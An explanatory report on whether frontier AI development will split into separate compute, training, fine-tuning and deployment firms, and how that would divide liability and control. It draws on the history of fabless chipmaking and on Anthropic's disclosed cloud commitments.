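# Will frontier AI split into specialized layers, and how would that shift liability and control?

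## The layers of frontier AI and what a split would mean

Frontier AI usually means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the products that run on them. Making such a product takes four stages. A data centre supplies computing power. A very large training run uses that computing power and a vast amount of text and images to produce a base model, a general system that others can adapt. Fine-tuning, a further and usually smaller round of training, adapts the base model to a purpose. Deployment makes the result available to users. Each stage counts as a layer because it could be a separate business.

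Some firms own several successive layers, which economists call vertical integration, and Google owns all four. The opposite is specialization, where separate firms each run a layer and sell to the next. Many chip companies specialized when they stopped manufacturing and paid other companies' factories to make their designs. If AI specializes in the same way, regulators and injured people who need a firm to act against would face more firms, each of which did less of the work.

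Some AI development work is already split among firms. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) recount in *AI Supply Chains* that early machine-learning projects ran from data collection to testing inside one organisation. Then came shared datasets, followed by paid labelling services, methods for adapting somebody else's trained model, and, after 2022, large base models that businesses could use without training their own. Hopkins and colleagues see this as a sign of a healthy, maturing industry, but warn that a fault in one firm's component can spread to many downstream products.

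### One assistant, four layers

In June 2026 Apple announced a rebuilt Siri, the assistant on its phones and computers. Lighter requests run on the device or on Apple's own servers. The hardest ones, which require long reasoning or operating other apps, go to a model named AFM 3 Cloud Pro. That model runs in data centres owned by Google, which competes with Apple in phones.

Computing is the bottom layer. The compute provider, in this case Google, rents out machines full of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, and the industry measures their use in chip-hours. NVIDIA designed the Blackwell GPUs used here, and another company manufactured them. A compute provider normally knows who its customer is, how many chips are running and for how long, and it can switch them off. Whether it can read the work on them depends on the set-up. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*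 describes a set-up that should let Google see very little, because nobody gets privileged access to a running machine and Apple's devices trust only software that carries Apple's cryptographic approval. These are Apple's promises about its own product, and it said the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer. It also promised to publish the software so that outsiders could check it.

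Base-model training is the layer above computing. It produces weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. The trainer can give customers the weights file, or keep it and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. The trainer knows what data the model was trained on and can change any part of it. A customer with the file can alter the model without seeing that data. A customer with only API access can write instructions for the model, and can fine-tune it if the trainer offers that service.

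It is hard to establish who trained the base model behind Siri. Apple says it built its family of models "in collaboration with Google", from a common foundation, and trained them on Google's own AI chips. In MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain ‘none’ of Google’s Gemini Assistant* (2026), Subramanya, who leads Apple's AI work, describes four of the five models as "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", meaning that they learned from answers Google's models had given. The Next Web's *Apple’s real AI story isn’t Siri* relays reports of a large custom model from Google for the heaviest reasoning. Who trained the base model matters because several laws put different duties on firms that make a base model and firms that modify one. A firm that learns from another model's answers has still made its own base model, while a firm that starts from another model's weights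 is a modifier.

Apple did the fine-tuning. By its own account, it combined supervised training, in which the model imitates worked examples, with several stages of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and the training strengthens whatever produced the better ones. It then compressed the weights and tuned this model for Nvidia's chips. The fine-tuning layer turns one set of weights into another, and the firm that runs it decides much of what users notice, such as how the model talks and what it refuses to do.

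The last layer is Siri itself, an application inside Apple's operating system. As the deployer, Apple decides which apps the model may operate and can withdraw the feature. This layer also handles the most private data. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, points out that an assistant working across apps needs deep access to data that Apple had walled off for years. Yet Apple says that nobody, including Apple, receives the data that goes to the servers. If so, Apple can change how the system handles those requests but cannot read them, while Google's cloud business cannot read them either and can affect how they are handled only by turning off the machines.

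### Make or buy

Economists treat Apple's choice to rent Google's machines but do its own fine-tuning as a make-or-buy question. The classic answer comes from Coase (1937), who asked in *The Nature of the Firm* why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well. He answered that using a market has costs, now called transaction costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. Over a long period, the buyer also cannot say in advance what it will want, whereas an employer can tell an employee what to do next. Roughly, a firm makes a thing itself when buying it would cost more, including transaction costs.

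The risk that matters most for AI is that once one firm has invested in serving another, the other can force it to accept worse terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagine an owner who installs a printing press for a publisher at an agreed $5,500 a day. The press costs the owner $4,000 a day in capital and $1,500 to run, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and offer only $4,000. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500, so the owner accepts and loses $1,500 a day. The first publisher could take almost $2,000 a day from the owner this way, the gap between the contract price and the second publisher's offer. Without a second publisher, the figure rises to $3,000, because the owner's only alternative would be to save the $1,500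 running cost and move the press elsewhere for the equivalent of $1,000 a day.

This is hold-up, in which one side exploits the other's dependence after the other has committed. A publisher with no other press available is just as exposed, because the press owner can suddenly report expensive breakdowns. A contract offers limited protection, since going to court is slow and a newspaper cannot wait. Both sides therefore spend money to protect themselves, the publisher on standby presses and the owner on equipment that would suit other customers. That spending is a loss even if neither side ever cheats.

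Klein and colleagues used this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. Books can wait, so their publishers can use any press in the country. Magazine publishers fall in between and tend to sign long contracts. Three cases from one trade prove little, but Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, counted more than 800 empirical tests of the idea by 2006 and called the results broadly corroborative. In Williamson's version, generic investments suit simple market contracts. As investments become more specific to one partner, long contracts and, at the extreme, common ownership work better. A buyer may start with plenty of bidders and find a few years later that it can deal with only one.

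Ownership has drawbacks too; otherwise a single firm would run everything. Williamson argues that a buyer who acquires a supplier cannot credibly promise to leave it alone. The new owner controls the accounts and can shift profits to itself, so the supplier's managers have less reason to work hard or maintain the equipment.

Applying the rule to AI means asking which investments are specific, and opinions differ. *Going Headless?* (2026), an analysis of firms that sell AI to particular professions, treats computing as generic because anyone can rent it. It locates the value in assets such as a licensed accountant's sign-off and the records a court will trust. This is persuasive for a start-up renting a few dozen GPUs, but much less so for a developer that needs a whole data centre for one training run, since the supplier may have to build it for that customer. At the layer above, a deployer's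 effort in adapting to one model is partly wasted if it switches to another. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show the trade-off when a developer and a deployer merge. The deployer no longer pays a licence fee, so it puts more effort into adaptation, but the merged firm must use its own model even when a newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt. Which effect is larger depends on the assumptions, so the analysis offers a way to think about mergers rather than a forecast of them.

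### Why a clear interface helps

Williamson's theory mostly takes the possible boundaries as given. Baldwin (2007), in *Where do transactions come from?*, asked why a sale is possible at some points in a production process. The parties must be able to define what is sold, count it and pay for it. In Baldwin's example, a medieval smithy supplies iron pot hooks to a kitchen. People within each workplace depend on one another from minute to minute, but all that passes between the two is a finished object that both sides understand. A sale is easy at that point and would be much harder in the middle of the forging. Baldwin calls this a thin crossing point and argues that industries tend to split at such points.

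A laptop maker and the firm that designs its disk drive can easily count finished drives, but their designs depend on each other, and they trade questions for months. If the contract covers only finished drives, each side has still sunk work into a design that fits the other's, and the hold-up problem returns. The firms can sometimes solve this by agreeing on an interface, a specification that lets each side work without constantly consulting the other. The interface leaves them less to coordinate and makes their investments less specific to each other, so new competitors can enter on either side.

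Chip-hours are fairly easy to define, measure and sell separately, and so are API calls, for which suppliers charge by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. The Next Web reports that Apple has added a layer to its developer tools that lets an app swap in another company's model, such as Anthropic's Claude. This kind of interface standardizes the form of the exchange but does little to specify quality, so a replacement model may connect properly and still do the job worse.

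Fine-tuning looks more like the disk drive. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes it as co-creation, in which the model provider supplies the base model and the computing, the downstream firm supplies data and expertise, and neither can finish alone. Hopkins and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model to a blended soup rather than Lego bricks, because nobody can tell from the result which contribution caused which behaviour. This makes it harder to price the work and to assign blame.

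### Between one firm and two

Full separation means neither side owns part of the other and each could change partners without serious loss. Few relationships in frontier AI meet that test. Williamson calls arrangements between market and firm the hybrid mode, and AI companies use several versions of it. Under a long contract, two companies fix volumes and prices for years but remain separately owned. A supplier can also buy a minority stake in its customer, which gives it an interest in the customer's success but not control. A firm that rents from a rival, as Apple does, depends on a company it competes with elsewhere for a vital input.

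In *On Labs and Fabs*, Aguirre (2024) mapped 25 leading companies and the 300 possible pairings among them. Most links between AI developers and cloud companies were strategic partnerships, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and both Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, a pattern Aguirre called "quasi-vertical integration". The map is more than two years old and the contracts are now much larger, but the reasons Aguirre suggested for the pattern still make sense. Developers want to secure computing for large training runs, the market is young and has no settled way for strangers to do business, and companies like to keep secrets. Aguirre offered these as hypotheses that still needed testing.

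Klein and colleagues resisted treating a long contract as a kind of ownership, because a party to a contract can still renege. Similarly, a developer with a ten-year supply deal can look as secure as one that owns its data centres until the supplier has a reason to demand better terms.

### Who answers, who pays, who can stop it

Accountability is the duty to answer for a system's safety by testing it, documenting it, and explaining to a regulator what went wrong. Liability is the duty to pay for harm. Control is the practical power to stop the system or change it. When one firm owns every layer, it holds all three, and people use the words almost interchangeably. A split would divide them among different firms.

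*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a guide for British policymakers, describes a tool that checks X-rays for lung cancer. Its developer uses another company's voice-recognition model to transcribe doctors' comments, and a hospital uses the finished product. If an update made the voice model occasionally drop the word "no", the hospital would still be accountable for the patient's care, and a court might make the tool's developer pay. But only the voice company could repair the model, and it might not know that the hospital uses it. Brown argues that the firms closest to the customer often lack the power or access to fix what they have sold, and recommends requiring information to flow both up and down the chain.

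Hopkins and colleagues define the loss of control more precisely. They represent the supply chain as a graph in which each model or dataset is a point, with an arrow to anything made from it. They call control dispersed when upstream firms can make a change that no adjustment at the final point could reverse. The last firm in the chain may then have no remedy except switching suppliers. The researchers also show, in theory and in experiments, that explanations of a model's decisions become less faithful as the chain gets longer or wider, which is a problem for any law that entitles people to an explanation.

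Open-weight models take this furthest. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights under a licence, and the original developer cannot switch off or correct the copies. Courts may still hold that developer liable, and regulators may still hold it accountable, even though it has permanently lost control of those copies. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) identifies this as the weak spot in any comparison with chips, because weights cost almost nothing to copy and a model developer has no equivalent of the physical barrier that protected chipmakers.

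Lawmakers who want to single out the most powerful models often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach 10^26. According to Aguirre, lawmakers choose this measure because computing is easier to measure and restrict than data or algorithms. The measure is simplest when one firm does all the training. If one company spends most of the operations on a base model and another spends the rest on fine-tuning, lawmakers have to decide whose total counts.

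The first question is which boundaries between layers will become boundaries between firms. The theory suggests looking for hand-overs that are easy to define and investments that would keep their value with another partner. The second question is who will be accountable, liable and in control at each boundary where firms do separate. The answers affect each other. Coase noticed that a sales tax applies to goods sold between firms but not to the same goods moved between departments of one firm, so the tax makes firms larger. A safety duty that applied only when a model changed hands would have the same effect, while a rule that let a company shed its duties by buying a model from another firm would encourage firms to split.

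## How chip design separated from chip manufacturing

In the 1970s a company that wanted to sell its own chips had to run its own factory. By 2020 about a third of the industry's revenue went to fabless firms, which design and sell chips but pay a foundry to make them. The change began in university classrooms, with a way of drawing a chip that did not depend on who would make it. It became a business when Taiwan's government helped pay for a factory run by a company that promised to have no products of its own. Meanwhile factories kept getting more expensive, so fewer designers could afford their own.

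### One firm, one factory

A chip starts as a disc of silicon called a wafer. The factory, or fab, coats the wafer with light-sensitive material, shines light through a patterned stencil called a mask, and etches the surface where the light has fallen. It repeats this with more masks to build up the transistors and the wires between them. Designers decide what patterns go on the masks. Each new generation of manufacturing, called a node, shrinks the patterns so that more circuits fit in the same area.

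Until the 1980s, the companies that designed chips also ran the fabs. These integrated device manufacturers included Texas Instruments and Intel. *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence* (Kuan and West, 2020) describes how each company's design files worked only with its own manufacturing process. Companies also kept their design rules secret, so an engineer without a fab could not find out how to draw a chip. These rules set limits on a drawing, such as how narrow a wire can be or how close it can run to the next one. Carver Mead, a Caltech professor and industry consultant, later recalled that the rules were much the same everywhere but that nobody would let an outsider see them.

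The earliest chip companies also built their own equipment. Pillai's *The Emergence of Tools Suppliers in the Semiconductor Industry* collects accounts from engineers who made furnaces and cameras at Fairchild and Texas Instruments. Julius Blank, one of Fairchild's founders, asked several manufacturers for a better furnace, but they told him the market was too small.

Pillai uses episodes like this to test an argument that the economist George Stigler made in 1951, building on Adam Smith. A young industry has too few customers for a specialist supplier to recover its upfront development costs, so each firm makes what it needs. Once the industry has grown, a specialist can spread those costs over many buyers and charge less than each would spend doing the work alone. Consistent with this argument, specialist toolmakers appeared in the 1960s. Their sales grew from about $0.3 billion in 1974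 to $34 billion in 2013, by which time chipmakers had stopped making tools altogether. Engineers' memories gathered decades later are weak evidence, but engineers from rival companies gave much the same account.

Chip manufacturing stayed in-house for about two decades longer than toolmaking did, so market size cannot have been the only obstacle. Chipmakers had been willing to hand their inventions to toolmakers, according to Pillai, but they were much less willing to show anyone their design rules.

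### Buying a rival's spare capacity

Starting a chip company in the early 1980s cost $5–10 million without manufacturing and $50–100 million with it, according to SemiWiki, a site about the chip industry. Some engineers who left big companies to start their own therefore bought wafers from integrated manufacturers that had spare production capacity. The manufacturers were glad to sell, since a fab costs a great deal whether or not it is busy.

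Chips and Technologies, founded in 1985, designed supporting chips for personal computers and had other companies manufacture them. McLellan (2017), in *Chips and Technologies*, calls it the first fabless company, though Xilinx has a rival claim. Venture capitalists could not see how a chip company could operate without a factory, so the first $1 million came from a property investor and another $3 million from Japanese investors, including the Mitsui group. Toshiba made one of the company's two chips, and Hitachi made the other at very low prices on production lines left empty by a slump. Mitsui had ties to both manufacturers and financed $50 million of inventory. The company earned $12 million in profit in its first four months of sales and went public 22 months after it opened, with a quarter of its original money unspent.

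This was partly luck, because a slump does not last. Kuan and West explain that manufacturers sold only the capacity they did not need, so it disappeared when their own chips sold well. Many also saw themselves as owners of any design they manufactured and wanted some of the rights to it. SemiWiki adds that the designer was sometimes buying from a competitor. In the terms that Klein and colleagues used for printing presses, a designer who had adapted a chip to one company's process was open to hold-up. A manufacturer could cause trouble without acting in bad faith, by putting its own products first, as most companies would.

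### A design that any factory could read

Mead tried making a chip in 1968 and visited Intel to see how its engineers did it. He found them cutting patterns by hand out of plastic film. In the 1970s, Mead and colleagues warned DARPA, the American military's research agency, that this could not continue, because each new manufacturing process put more circuits on a chip and the people drawing the circuits would not be able to keep up. The group proposed letting computer makers design their own chips, which meant making design independent of the details of any one factory.

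Mead and Lynn Conway, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote a textbook with simpler design rules that used proportions instead of measurements. A rule might require a metal wire to be three units wide, and the fab would supply the size of the unit. If one unit was 2 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), the wire would be 6 microns wide. When the fab improved and the unit shrank to 1.5 microns, the same drawing gave a wire of 4.5 microns, so the designer did not have to start again. Rules that suit several fabs cannot make full use of any one of them, and Douglas Fairbairn, who founded one of the early design companies, told Kuan and West that this tradeoff was deliberate.

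Designers also needed a way to send the drawing. The leading file format belonged to the company Calma, which refused to share it with Caltech. Ivan Sutherland, who headed Mead's department, worked with two colleagues to write an open format instead, the Caltech Intermediate Form. Kuan and West estimate from the page count of its specification that it was less than a third as complex as a basic word-processing format.

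The handoff between design and manufacturing could be simple because a fab coats, exposes and etches wafers the same way whatever the masks show, much as a darkroom develops every photograph the same way. The manufacturer does not need to know what the circuit is for. Baldwin would call this a thin crossing point, because a file of shapes goes one way and finished wafers come back.

Cost was still a problem, since a student project needs only a handful of chips. Conway addressed it by putting many people's designs on one wafer and splitting the cost among them. In 1978 a class that Conway taught at MIT sent its designs to California over the ARPANET, the predecessor of the internet. Hewlett-Packard made the chips, and the students had them after the winter break. The next year Conway ran the scheme for 11 universities, which submitted 124 designs and got chips back 29 days later.

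DARPA then paid for a permanent service called MOSIS, which opened in 1981 at the University of Southern California. MOSIS collected designs by email, combined them and bought time on other companies' production lines, as it had no fab of its own. DARPA funded it partly to train students and partly because the armed forces, which were buying ever more electronics, did not want to rely on a few suppliers for parts that no one else could make.

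Kuan and West argue from this that governments may have to pay for an interface, because established firms have little reason to create one that lets in competitors. The argument fits what Silicon Valley did at the time, but they studied a single industry, and nobody knows what chipmakers would have done by 1995 without DARPA. The format itself turned out to matter less than the demonstration that a stranger's fab could make a working chip from nothing but a file. By 1988 engineers had seen this done, and MOSIS was also accepting designs in Calma's format, which the company no longer kept secret.

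Electronic design automation software completed the separation of design from manufacturing. It turns a designer's description of a circuit into the shapes that make up the chip's layout and checks them against a fab's rules. Chip History, an online archive, credits this software with separating design from the manufacturing process, which made it possible to divide the industry. The software still connects designers and manufacturers. In SEMI's *Qualcomm's Lu Dai on Bridging the Silicon Divide*, Dai says that the two speak different languages and that design software helps translate.

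### A foundry with no products

Mead and George Lewicki, a former student who helped run MOSIS, predicted in 1982 that factories would make chips to order, as forges make parts for machine builders. Silicon Valley was not interested. A few manufacturers did some work for outsiders, but only as a sideline. Mead found a more receptive audience in Taiwan, where officials at the national technology research institute had invited him after his doctoral student Marina Chen wrote to them. In 1985 the institute hired Morris Chang, a longtime Texas Instruments executive, as its president. Within weeks a minister asked Chang for a plan for a semiconductor company.

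Chang had almost no fabless firms to sell to because no foundry existed to supply them, a common difficulty when an industry is about to divide. But he had noticed that many designers at large companies wanted to leave and could not raise the money for a fab. He reasoned that if a foundry existed, they would leave and become its customers. In an oral history that Kuan and West quote, Chang denied having foreseen the fabless industry: "I only hoped for it".

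Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) opened in 1987. *TSMC 30 Years Ago Today* (McLellan, 2018) quotes a speech that TSMC's first chief executive, James Dykes, gave to investors in January 1988. The Taiwanese government owned 48% of the company and the Dutch electronics company Philips owned 28%. Dykes said that TSMC could have no designs or products of its own. When TSMC asked customers what worried them, the most common answer was "My foundry should be my partner, not my competitor". The investors mostly wanted to know who would need so much capacity.

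The pledge worked because it changed TSMC's incentives. A manufacturer that sells its own chips can profit by delaying a rival's order or learning from its design. A foundry with no chips of its own has nothing to put ahead of its customers' orders, and it loses business if designers stop trusting it. Outsiders could also check that TSMC kept the pledge, because a company cannot sell chips in secret.

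Neutrality helps a foundry but is not strictly necessary. In 2020 Samsung was both the second-largest foundry and the world's largest chipmaker. Kuan and West note that it had long made chips for Apple and Qualcomm, partly to help pay for developing its own chips.

TSMC started two nodes behind the integrated manufacturers, according to SemiWiki, and licensed its first processes from Philips. After four or five years it was one node behind and orders were arriving quickly. It took about ten years to catch up. Its early customers were mostly integrated manufacturers, because they had their own design software and libraries of ready-made circuits. To reach start-ups, TSMC had to help other companies provide these. SemiWiki recounts that Don Brooks, a later chief executive, persuaded the board to open TSMC's design rules to software companies and to firms that license circuit designs. Secrecy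 about such rules had kept outsiders from designing chips. New customers could now buy tools that already fitted TSMC's process.

### Why it paid to share a factory

Yeung, Huang and Xing's *From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere?* puts the cost of a leading-edge fab at about $200 million in 1983 and well over $20 billion in the early 2020s. A rough calculation shows why this favoured sharing fabs. Suppose a $200 million fab can process 10,000 wafers a month and is out of date after five years. If it is always full, it processes 600,000 wafers, and the building and machines cost about $330 per wafer. A start-up that needs 500 wafers a month would use only 30,000, at about $6,700 each. Twenty such start-ups could fill the fab and pay the lower price. This is Stigler's argument applied to a factory, and it holds only if there are enough start-ups to share the fab.

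Sharing a fab also reduces the risk that it will sit empty. Macher, Mowery and Di Minin, in *Semiconductors*, point out that design cycles were getting shorter and product lives harder to predict, so a company could not be sure that one product would fill a fab built for it. A foundry makes products for many customers, so strong orders from one may offset weak orders from another. If 25 customers of equal size each have orders that typically swing by 50%, independently of one another, the total typically swings by only 10%.

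The swings are often related, however, because the whole chip industry has booms and slumps. A boom that began in 1993 filled the foundries. The governments of Taiwan and Singapore declined to subsidize another round of building, and fabless firms, which existed because they did not have to pay for factories, temporarily had to put up large parts of the cost of new fabs to be sure of getting wafers.

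The fabless share of industry revenue rose slowly at first. Macher and colleagues put it at just under 4% in 1994 and above 15% in 2004. Yeung and colleagues put it at 7.6% in 2000 and about a third, or $153 billion, in 2020. These figures come from different compilers but are consistent. In the early 1980s many observers instead expected the industry to consolidate into a few integrated giants. McLellan recalls that even after fabless firms appeared, most people thought the successful ones would eventually build fabs, but none did. In 1991 Jerry Sanders, the co-founder of the processor company AMD, said that "Real men have fabs". AMD became fabless in 2009, which Yeung and colleagues say saved it from the edge of bankruptcy.

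After the split, chip designers no longer had to depend on a rival's fab, but they came to depend on a few suppliers that did not compete with them. The economics that made one shared factory cheaper than twenty private ones also made one very large foundry cheaper than several small ones. By 2022 TSMC made well over 85% of the most advanced chips, which is why governments came to see it as a place to enforce export controls. Design software also became concentrated. Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor had 75% of that market in 2021, though the whole sector accounts for only about 3% of semiconductor sales.

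### How much the engineers have to talk

Some designers kept their own fabs even though sharing was much cheaper. Monteverde (1995), in *Technical Dialog as an Incentive for Vertical Integration in the Semiconductor Industry*, proposed that this was because some products require "unstructured technical dialog" between design and fabrication engineers, meaning back-and-forth that a specification written in advance can't replace. For example, a designer might ask whether the process could tolerate a slightly thinner layer, and the process engineer might reply that a different layout would make the thinner layer unnecessary. Such exchanges are easy within one company, but two companies have to settle who pays for the time, who owns the resulting idea and how much each side can reveal.

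Monteverde predicted that the more of this dialog a firm's products needed, the more it would gain from doing both stages itself, so only firms whose products needed very little could efficiently do without a fab. Monteverde tested this on relatively young American chip companies, a sensible choice because an older company might own a fab merely because it was founded before there were foundries. The relationship held after controlling for rival explanations. It is still a correlation, and causation may run both ways, since a firm without a fab may avoid products that need constant discussion.

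Two later studies reached similar conclusions. In *Technological Development and the Boundaries of the Firm*, Macher (2006) measured how well chip manufacturers solved development problems. Integrated firms did better on complex, poorly defined problems, while specialists did better on simple, well-defined ones. *Design complexity, vertical disintegration and knowledge organization in the semiconductor industry* (Dibiaggio, 2007) compared two similar development projects that firms had organised differently. Separate firms could do the work well provided they had a long-term relationship, so dialog does not strictly require common ownership.

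### Where design and manufacturing stayed together

Memory chip companies kept design and manufacturing together. Macher and colleagues found that combining the two had the greatest advantages at the leading edge, especially in DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Most of a memory chip is one tiny cell repeated billions of times, so improving the chip largely means improving how the fab makes that cell. Memory is also a standard product that sells in enormous volumes, so a successful maker can fill a fab with its own chips. Samsung, Hynix and Micron, the big memory makers, were all among the five largest chip companies in 2018.

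Intel kept its fabs for a similar reason, since demand for its own processors was enough to fill them. For decades this looked like a strength. From the late 2010s, however, Intel had repeated trouble developing nodes below 10 nanometres, and Yeung and colleagues described it in 2023 as still struggling to catch up with TSMC and Samsung. They put annual investment in 2021–2023 at $30–36 billion for TSMC and $20–27 billion for Intel. An integrated firm can solve difficult problems internally but has to pay for the solution from its own sales, while a foundry can draw on the sales of all its customers. Intel's case alone cannot show which advantage is usually larger.

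After interviews with 60 companies and 15 research institutions involved in chip design, Ernst (2004) warned in *Limits to Modularity* that the split might reverse. Companies were putting whole systems on one chip, and transistors were becoming so small that manufacturing details affected whether a design would work. Checking a design had come to take 60–70% of hardware design time. Simple shared rules were no longer enough, and Ernst thought power was moving back towards integrated manufacturers and large electronics companies.

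Ernst drew on a theory by the management scholar Henry Chesbrough, who argued that technologies move in cycles. When a technology is new, nobody fully understands how its parts affect one another, and a single firm can work this out best. Once engineers understand the interactions, they can write them down, and specialists take over. Eventually the established design reaches its limits, and the search for a better one starts the cycle again. In Chesbrough's main example, the disk drive, companies that made both heads and drives adopted a new type of recording head years before companies that bought heads from others.

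Ernst was right about the engineering but, judging by the figures to 2020, wrong about who would win. The fabless share of revenue roughly doubled after 2004. Foundries and their customers coped by working together more closely without merging, much as Dykes had predicted in 1988, when he wrote that they would share investment plans and exchange technical knowledge. Being the first to use a new node remains expensive. Dai notes that only a few companies have the skill and money to do it, because the earliest users have to work out the node's problems with the foundry.

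Kapoor, in *Persistence of Integration in the Face of Specialization*, found that the integrated companies that survived had also changed. They concentrated on innovations that required changes to several stages at once, and they did business with specialists. The industry ended up as a mixture of integrated and specialized companies, with the boundary between them varying by product.

### Testing for a split elsewhere

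Chesbrough pointed out that engineers may be able to divide a product into parts without there being a working market in those parts. As Ernst summarises the theory, a market needs four further things: knowledge of how the parts interact has to spread beyond one firm, buyers and sellers need a common language for specifying a part, they must be able to verify what they get, and there must be enough capable suppliers for buyers to switch. Adding the lessons from chips about cost, dialog and trust gives six conditions to check in other industries.

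1. One stage costs far more than a typical user can justify alone. Divide the output of the smallest efficient plant by what one user needs. If the answer is 20, sharing should pay. If it is close to one, as it is for a large memory maker, expect the user to own the plant.
2. There are enough users to fill a specialist's plant, and their demand does not all rise and fall together. Where three customers provide most of the orders, the supplier depends on them as much as they depend on it.
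3. The hand-over fits in a specification that outsiders can get. A good test is to send the same specification to two suppliers and measure how much work it takes to make the second version perform like the first.
4. Both sides can tell whether the supplier delivered what it promised and, if the product fails, whose work caused the failure. Long arguments about fault are a sign that this condition does not hold.
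5. Engineers on the two sides can do most of their work without unplanned discussion, or the firms have a relationship long and secure enough to support it. Integrated firms that bring out each new generation well before specialists do are evidence against a split.
6. The supplier has little to gain from exploiting its customers. Check whether it sells competing products or claims rights in the customer's work, and how many months a customer would need to move to somebody else.

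The sixth condition can be relaxed, as Samsung's foundry business shows, and so can the fifth, though long contracts then start to resemble the hybrids that Williamson described. The third looks hardest to do without. In the 1970s fabs were already expensive and designers wanted to leave their employers, but hardly anyone could start a fabless firm until outsiders could design a chip that another company's factory could make.

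An industry could meet all six conditions and stay integrated for years, because somebody must also have a reason to create the interface. In chips, that was a military agency that bought electronics but did not sell them. An industry can also stop meeting the conditions. If Chesbrough is right about cycles, the third and fifth are most likely to fail just after a major change in the technology, so anyone using them should check them again with each new generation.

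## Anthropic's rented computing and Google's ownership of every layer

Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on other companies' machines, much as a fabless chip firm relies on a foundry. It made its accounts public on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company offers its shares to the public. The offering raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

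Google, by contrast, designs its own AI chips, runs data centres full of them, trains its Gemini models there and builds those models into its own products. It is also a shareholder in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers.

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The June total amounts to roughly $670 of future rent for every dollar Anthropic spent on things it would own. Its other fixed or minimum purchase commitments rose over the same six months from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion.

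Anthropic commits so far ahead because it has to order computing 12 to 18 months before using it, and it says customers already want more than it can supply. Ordering late costs more. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, about half its computing bill, at prices it called significantly higher than those in its multi-year deals. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic attributed a $567 million operating loss mainly to this spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

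### What Anthropic owes, and to whom

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's cloud commitments at no less than $475 billion. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the terms for the four largest suppliers.

| Supplier | Commitment in the October filing | Runs until | How it can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
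| Google | about $114.5 billion, minimum | July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion, minimum | April 2036 | The same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion, minimum | May 2033 | The same, and Anthropic can cancel any capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceX | $120.5 billion, maximum | 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice once the first months have passed |
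| Others, including Nscale and Lambda | about $85 billion | varies | Some contracts depend on the supplier finding finance or premises |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. This protects the clouds from the hold-up that the press owner suffered in Klein and colleagues' example. Anthropic bears the risk of weak demand instead, and it cannot pass much of it on, because many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. It does have reserves to draw on. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) compares the $69.8 billion due in the year after September with $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments.

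Press reports have given many different totals for these commitments, mostly because they draw on documents from different dates and only some include chip leases. The earliest figure, $518 billion, comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which carried the Reuters story, gives enough detail to rebuild it: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion in equipment leases related to the chip company Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX and a little over $20 billion for AMD. The first four items make up the 80% that Anthropic said it could not cancel or had to pay for regardless of use.

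Kahn's $475 billion comes from the public filing a month later and excludes the chip leases, which would bring the total to as much as $750 billion. "At least" is slightly misleading, because the sum includes SpaceX's $120.5 billion, which is a maximum. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds $417 billion of contracts to $125–150 billion of Google's chips for 2028 to 2031. It dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which can't be right if purchases and leases together came to only about $105 billion on that day.

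*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) both give a total of about $800 billion. That may come from adding the June purchases and leases to the roughly $245 billion of obligations that Anthropic took on afterwards, which gives $832 billion, although Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's categories overlap. On 2 November Anthropic supplied the figure it had left blank, $895.4 billion. This is the best total to use, but about $213.8 billion of it either depends on conditions, such as a supplier raising money or obtaining permits, or falls under contracts that a party already has the right to terminate.

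### Suppliers that are also rivals and shareholders

Anthropic told investors that its business would suffer if outside computing were "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply it with computing, invest in it, use and resell its models, and develop competing ones. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned that these companies could put their own computing needs first and learn about its plans from its orders.

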